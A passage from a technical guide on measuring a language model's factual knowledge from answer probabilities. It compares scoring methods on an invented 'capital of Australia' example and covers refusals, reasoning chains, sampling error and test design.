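Refusals cause a different problem because they belong to neither the correct class nor a control class of wrong answers. Wagner and Abend's coin example includes a third category for invalid responses, and a knowledge test needs one too. Suppose a model gives the correct class a probability of 0.08, the wrong answers 0.02 and refusals 0.90. The log-ratio of correct to wrong answers is log 4, or 1.39, the same as in the New York example, where the two classes had 0.52 and 0.13, even though this model would refuse nine times out of ten.

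P(A|q) alone misleads in the opposite direction, because a value of 0.08 looks like ignorance even if the model is following a rule against answering that kind of question. Reporting the share of refusals next to both figures lets readers tell the two cases apart. The tester can also ask the model to guess, or fix the first words of its reply so that an answer has to follow. Both methods instead measure what the model would say if it did answer. If the model refuses only when it is unsure, these answers may be much less reliable than the ones it gives freely.

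### Reasoning before the answer

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Each reasoning text r can lead to a different answer, so the probability of the correct class is a sum over all of them:

P(A|q) = sum of P(r|q) × P(A|q, r) for every reasoning text r

Suppose a model has to name the capital of Australia. In 60% of its reasoning texts it settles on Canberra, and in 40% on Sydney. It then assigns a probability of 0.99 to that city and 0.01 to the other. The correct value of P(A|q) for Canberra is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01, or about 0.60. A tester who reads the probability of Canberra after a single reasoning text will get either 0.99 or 0.01. That number mostly measures whether the model sticks to a conclusion it has written down.

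The tester can't list every reasoning text but can sample many of them and average P(A|q, r). With 100 samples, the estimate in this example has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The tester has to average the probabilities. Averaging the log-likelihoods instead would give the equivalent of a probability of 0.16, because log P(A|q, r) is very negative for the texts that lead to Sydney.

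Counting the final answers works almost as well here, since each reasoning text makes one answer nearly certain. It is also the only option if the provider hides the reasoning. Answers with the same meaning but different wording must still be grouped, and ten samples are as unreliable as they are for semantic entropy.

Turning the reasoning off, or scoring an answer directly after the question, measures what the model can produce at once. The sum above also includes what the model can work out or remember while reasoning. For example, a model may know when two writers were born but need to write both dates down to tell who was born first. If it gives the right answer a low probability without reasoning, that doesn't show that it lacks either date. Zhao and colleagues left reasoning out of their comparison because their methods don't fit it naturally, so their agreement figures may not carry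 over to models that reason.

### Access to the probabilities

Some tests are impossible without the provider's cooperation. Hu and Levy had to leave out OpenAI's chat models in 2023 because the company didn't provide their token probabilities. Two days before a conference accepted the paper, OpenAI also stopped providing the log-probabilities of arbitrary tokens for one of its GPT-3.5 models. Access can differ between models from the same company and change at short notice, so a tester needs to check the current documentation for the exact model, especially whether probabilities are available for text the tester supplies or only for text the model writes.

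| What the tester can get | What the tester can measure |
|---|---|
| The model's weights | The probability of any string, and internal scores such as probes |
| Log-probabilities for any supplied text | Sums, maxima and ratios over lists of answers |
| Log-probabilities for the few most likely tokens at each step | Answers the model writes itself, and one-token answers that are among those few |
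| Text only | Shares of sampled answers, and stated confidence |

The last two rows are a serious limitation for answers that a model rarely gives, because sampling can easily miss them.

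## One question scored by every method

A tester who can read every probability still has to decide which ones to add up and what to compare them with, and these choices can change the result for a single question. Here are invented probabilities for a model's complete answers to "What is the capital of Australia?", chosen so that the methods give different results.

| Complete answer | Probability |
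|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 0.30 |
| "It's Canberra" | 0.08 |
| "Canberra, ACT" | 0.04 |
| "Sydney" | 0.34 |
| "Sydney, NSW" | 0.02 |
| "Melbourne" | 0.07 |
| All other text | 0.15 |

ACT and NSW are the territory and the state that contain the two cities. Each probability includes the chance that the model ends its answer there, so the tester can add the probabilities.

### Canberra against Sydney

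The most probable string is "Sydney", so any test that scores one string per answer would mark the model wrong. If the tester adds up the probabilities of each answer's wordings, Canberra leads by 0.42 to 0.36. Scoring only the plain name understates Canberra more than Sydney, because the model gives 29% of Canberra's probability to other wordings, compared with 6% of Sydney's.

Scoring each city by its most probable wording, as ParaEval does, gives Canberra 0.30 and Sydney 0.34, so Sydney again scores higher. But ParaEval's formula leaves out the probability that the answer stops there, so its figure for "Canberra" would also include "Canberra, ACT" and any other longer answer that begins with "Canberra". That raises the scores to at least 0.34 for Canberra and 0.36 for Sydney. If another 0.03 of the probability went to "Canberra is the capital", and no other text began with "Sydney", ParaEval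 would choose Canberra.

Averaging the log-probabilities and converting back to a probability gives 0.099 for Canberra and 0.082 for Sydney. Canberra leads, but adding one more correct wording with a probability of 0.001 would reduce its score to 0.031.

The control class matters as much as the pooling. If the class contains all the listed false answers, Melbourne's 0.07 brings its total to 0.43, just above Canberra's 0.42. TruthfulQA's MC2 score would be 0.42 / 0.85, or 49.4%. The model names Canberra more often than any other city, but it gives a listed false answer slightly more often than a listed true one.

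*Inside-Out* compares each correct string with each wrong one, so the three correct and three wrong strings form nine pairs. The model ranks "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" above both "Sydney, NSW" and "Melbourne", but it ranks "Canberra, ACT" above only "Sydney, NSW". It ranks five of the nine pairs correctly, so K is 56% and K* is 0.

Dividing by length can change this order too. In the Volvo example from Gekhman and colleagues, it moved "BMW Group" (0.114) just above "Volvo" (0.110) and lowered K from 3/8 to 2/8.

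Semantic entropy is about 1.20 if all the other text counts as one group, and higher if that text has several meanings.

### The same answers after other prompts

The remaining methods also need each city's probability after other prompts. The probabilities in the table are invented, and each is the total for all wordings of a city. Each ratio is the city's probability after the original question (0.42 or 0.36) divided by its probability after the other prompt.

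| Other prompt | Canberra | Ratio | Sydney | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral lead-in, such as "The city is" | 0.01 | 42 | 0.09 | 4 |
| Other questions about Australia | 0.02 | 21 | 0.12 | 3 |
| Questions about other countries' capitals | 0.001 | 420 | 0.002 | 180 |

The logs of the ratios in the first row are the PMI scores that Holtzman and colleagues proposed, 3.74 for Canberra and 1.39 for Sydney. Canberra's lead of 2.35 is the sum of two differences in log probability. After the question, Canberra is ahead by log(0.42/0.36), or 0.15. Without the question, Sydney is ahead by log(0.09/0.01), or 2.20, and PMI adds this to Canberra's lead. More than nine tenths of the lead therefore comes from Sydney being the more common name.

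The result is stable, since the two scores would be equal only if Canberra's baseline were 0.105, more than ten times higher than it is. But the score measures how much the question raises Canberra's probability, and this model will still answer "Sydney" about a third of the time when a user asks for the capital.

KaRR is the square root of the product of the ratios in the other two rows. Canberra scores √(21 × 420), or about 94, and Sydney scores √(3 × 180), or about 23. Both scores are above Dong and colleagues' threshold of 22, so Sydney passes too, although it is the false answer.

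Sydney passes because its ratio is 180. The model rarely names Sydney as the capital of any other country, so mentioning Australia makes Sydney much more probable. The second row is better evidence of what the model knows about the capital. Asking for the capital rather than something else about Australia makes Canberra 21 times more probable, but Sydney only 3 times more probable.

### One missing wording

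The list of answers is also uneven, because it includes "It's Canberra" but not "It's Sydney", which the model probably gives sometimes too. The table shows what happens when the tester leaves out one wording, or finds that 0.07 of the probability counted as other text belonged to "It's Sydney".

| Change to the list | Canberra | Sydney | All listed false answers | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
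| None | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 5 of 9 (56%) |
| Without "It's Canberra" | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| Without "Canberra, ACT" | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 4 of 6 (67%) |
| Without "Sydney, NSW" | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| With "It's Sydney" at 0.07 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 7 of 12 (58%) |

Leaving out "It's Canberra" makes Sydney the winner. Leaving out "Sydney, NSW" reverses the other close result, so that Canberra beats all the false answers together by 0.42 to 0.41.

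K, which compares strings in pairs, can move in the opposite direction from the sums. Every correct string is more probable than "Sydney, NSW", so removing that string lowers K from 56% to 33%, even though it raises Canberra's share of the summed probability. Adding "It's Sydney" raises K slightly but makes Sydney's sum larger than Canberra's.

K* is even more fragile, because one string can change it from 1 to 0. Gekhman and colleagues observed this when they scored answers by string probability. For some questions, the sampled wordings of the correct answer scored higher than every wrong answer, but the wording in the source data did not, so adding it meant the model no longer counted as having "full knowledge". They also warn that one wrongly labelled answer can flip K* in either direction, so they use K as their main measure.

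The KaRR result can change as well. Without "Sydney, NSW", Sydney's score falls from 23.2 to 21.9, just below the threshold. This assumes that the wording is so rare after the other prompts that leaving it out doesn't change the baselines. The PMI result is much less sensitive. Leaving out "It's Canberra" would lower Canberra's ratio only from 42 to 34, even if its baseline didn't fall at all.

The tester can work out how much the unlisted answers could matter, using the same reasoning as Wiegreffe and colleagues' upper limit on competition between wordings. Canberra's summed probability is 0.06 higher than Sydney's, and the other text has 0.15. If more than 0.06 of that were unlisted wordings of Sydney, Sydney could win. Unlisted answers can't change the comparison of best wordings, at least for complete strings, because no unlisted string can have a probability above 0.15, which is too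 low to overtake "Canberra" or "Sydney".

Real lists have the same problem. Janeiro and colleagues pooled paraphrases from three language models and drew 50 random selections of each size. In their 1B models, the English–Spanish gap on ARC-Easy shrank from 2.3 points with one wording per option to 0.5 points with 13.

### Separating 0.42 from 0.36 by sampling

A tester who can't read the probabilities has to sample answers and count them. To find out how many samples are enough, score each answer 1 if it means Canberra, −1 if it means Sydney and 0 otherwise. The expected score is the gap between the two cities, 0.42 − 0.36 = 0.06. The squared score is 1 for either city, so its expected value is 0.42 + 0.36 = 0.78. The variance is the expected square minus the square of the expected score:

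0.78 − 0.06² = 0.7764

Le, Diop and Al-Emadi (2013), in *Practical Guidance on Calculating Sampling Error in Election Polls*, use the same scoring to test whether one candidate is really ahead of another. The average of n independent samples has a standard error of √(0.7764/n). At the usual 95% level, the observed gap has to be at least 1.96 standard errors, so for a gap of 0.06

n = 1.96² × 0.7764 / 0.06² ≈ 829

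Le and colleagues warn against two shortcuts. Comparing the gap with the margin of error for Canberra's share alone would suggest that 260 samples are enough. Waiting until the separate confidence intervals for the two cities stop overlapping would take about 1,010 samples.

Even with 829 samples, the tester would detect the difference only about half the time, because the observed gap is as likely to fall below 0.06 as above it. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the tester replaces 1.96 with 1.96 + 0.84, which gives about 1,690 samples. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this sample-size formula for choosing the number of questions in a test, and here it is used to choose the number of repeated answers to one question.

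With 100 samples, Sydney would come out ahead about 23% of the time. KScope uses 100 samples and would probably give the status "conflicting correct", because a split of 42 to 36 could easily arise by chance.

Lowering the temperature doesn't help, because it distorts the shares. At a temperature of 0, this model would repeat a single answer, probably "Sydney", and Canberra's share would drop from 42% to 0%. The distortion can also raise a score. In one of Miller's examples, a temperature of 0 raises a model's expected score from 67% to 75%. He advises testers to read the probabilities directly whenever the model doesn't need to reason before answering. For the Australian question, that would remove the sampling error and leave only the uncertainty about unlisted wordings.

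### The methods side by side

| Method | What it pools, and how | What it compares with | Result for Canberra | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single string | Nothing | The most probable wrong string | Behind, 0.30 to 0.34 | Every other wording |
| ParaEval | Wordings of each answer, by taking the highest | Each wrong answer in its best wording | Behind, 0.30 to 0.34 (complete strings) | Probability spread over many wordings |
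| Summed class | Wordings of each answer, by adding | One wrong answer at a time | Ahead, 0.42 to 0.36 | Unlisted wordings, and the combined weight of several wrong answers |
| MC2 | All true answers and all false answers, by adding | All listed false answers together | Just behind, at 49.4% | Which true or false answer the model favours |
| PMI | One string in the original method, the whole class here | The same answer without the question | Ahead, 3.74 to 1.39 | Whether the model is likely to give the answer |
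| KaRR | Aliases by adding, prompts by a weighted average | The same answer with other relations and other subjects | Known, at 94 | False answers that also pass, such as Sydney at 23 |
| *Inside-Out* (K) | Nothing, but it counts every pair of strings | Each wrong string in turn | 5 of 9 pairs | How often the model uses each wording |
| Semantic entropy | Sampled answers with the same meaning, by adding | Nothing | At least 1.20 for the question as a whole | Whether the leading answer is true |
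| KScope | Sampled answers over 20 paraphrased questions, by counting | An even spread, then the other leading answers | Probably "conflicting correct" | Small differences, and answers too rare to appear |

The *Inside-Out* row uses string probability, and a probe could rank the same nine pairs differently.

### Designing a test

1. Fix the claim. A tester might want to show that the model usually answers "Canberra", which is false here because 0.42 is less than half. Another claim is that the model gives Canberra more probability than any other city, which is true for the listed wordings. A third is that the model connects Canberra with being the capital, which requires changing the relation in the question. The tester should choose the claim and its control class before seeing the results. Otherwise, with probabilities like these, it is easy to find a method that supports whichever conclusion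 the tester prefers.

2. Build both classes by one rule. If "It's Canberra" is on the list, "It's Sydney" and "It's Melbourne" belong there too. For their 1B English model on ARC-Easy, Janeiro and colleagues found that better wordings raised the scores of wrong options more than those of right ones, so the original wrong options had probably been easy to reject partly because of awkward phrasing. Their program deletes wordings that differ only in capital letters, punctuation or articles. This makes sense when taking a maximum, but a sum should include both "Canberra" and "Canberra." with a full stop, since each is a separate string with its own probability. The tester should keep adding wordings until the unlisted probability is smaller than the lead, if the budget allows. ParaEval's extra wordings roughly tripled the amount of text to process, and raised the average running time for the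 8B models from 23 to 55 seconds on eight GPUs.

3. Check equivalence. Somebody has to read each string as a complete reply to this particular question. "Canberra, NSW" names the right city but puts it in the wrong state, so the tester needs a rule for partly correct answers. It makes sense to check the most probable strings first, because a wrong label moves a string's probability out of one class and into the other. If the checker marked "Canberra, ACT" as false, Canberra's deficit against all the false answers would grow from 0.01 to 0.09.

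4. Vary the prompt. The tester should repeat the measurement with several wordings of the question and average the probabilities, but also report the range. Suppose a second prompt gives Canberra 0.30 and Sydney 0.50. The averages are then 0.36 and 0.43, so Sydney wins overall, and a reader should know that the two prompts disagreed. The labels around the question matter too. When Janeiro and colleagues replaced English labels with Spanish ones for their Spanish model, the log-likelihood of an answer's first token rose by a median of 1.03 for correct options and 0.89 for wrong ones, while later tokens hardly changed. An unsuitable prompt can therefore hurt right answers slightly more than wrong ones.

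5. Report the raw probabilities with the ratio. A log-ratio of 0.15 fits 0.42 against 0.36, but also 0.0042 against 0.0036. The report should include the share of refusals and other unlisted text, and the baselines if the tester uses PMI or KaRR.

6. State the uncertainty across questions. The result for Australia is weak evidence about how many capitals the model knows, even if the tester measures it perfectly. If the questions are an independent sample, the standard error of the average score is the standard deviation of the questions' scores divided by the square root of the number of questions. Ten paraphrases each of 50 questions don't count as 500 independent questions, though, and Miller recommends a correction for such groups. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correction tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34. To compare two models, the tester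 should give both the same questions and analyse the difference on each one, which removes some of the noise from easy and hard questions. In Miller's example, a test still needs about 970 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 3 percentage points. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, go further and fit a statistical model to the results, which also estimates how difficult each question is.
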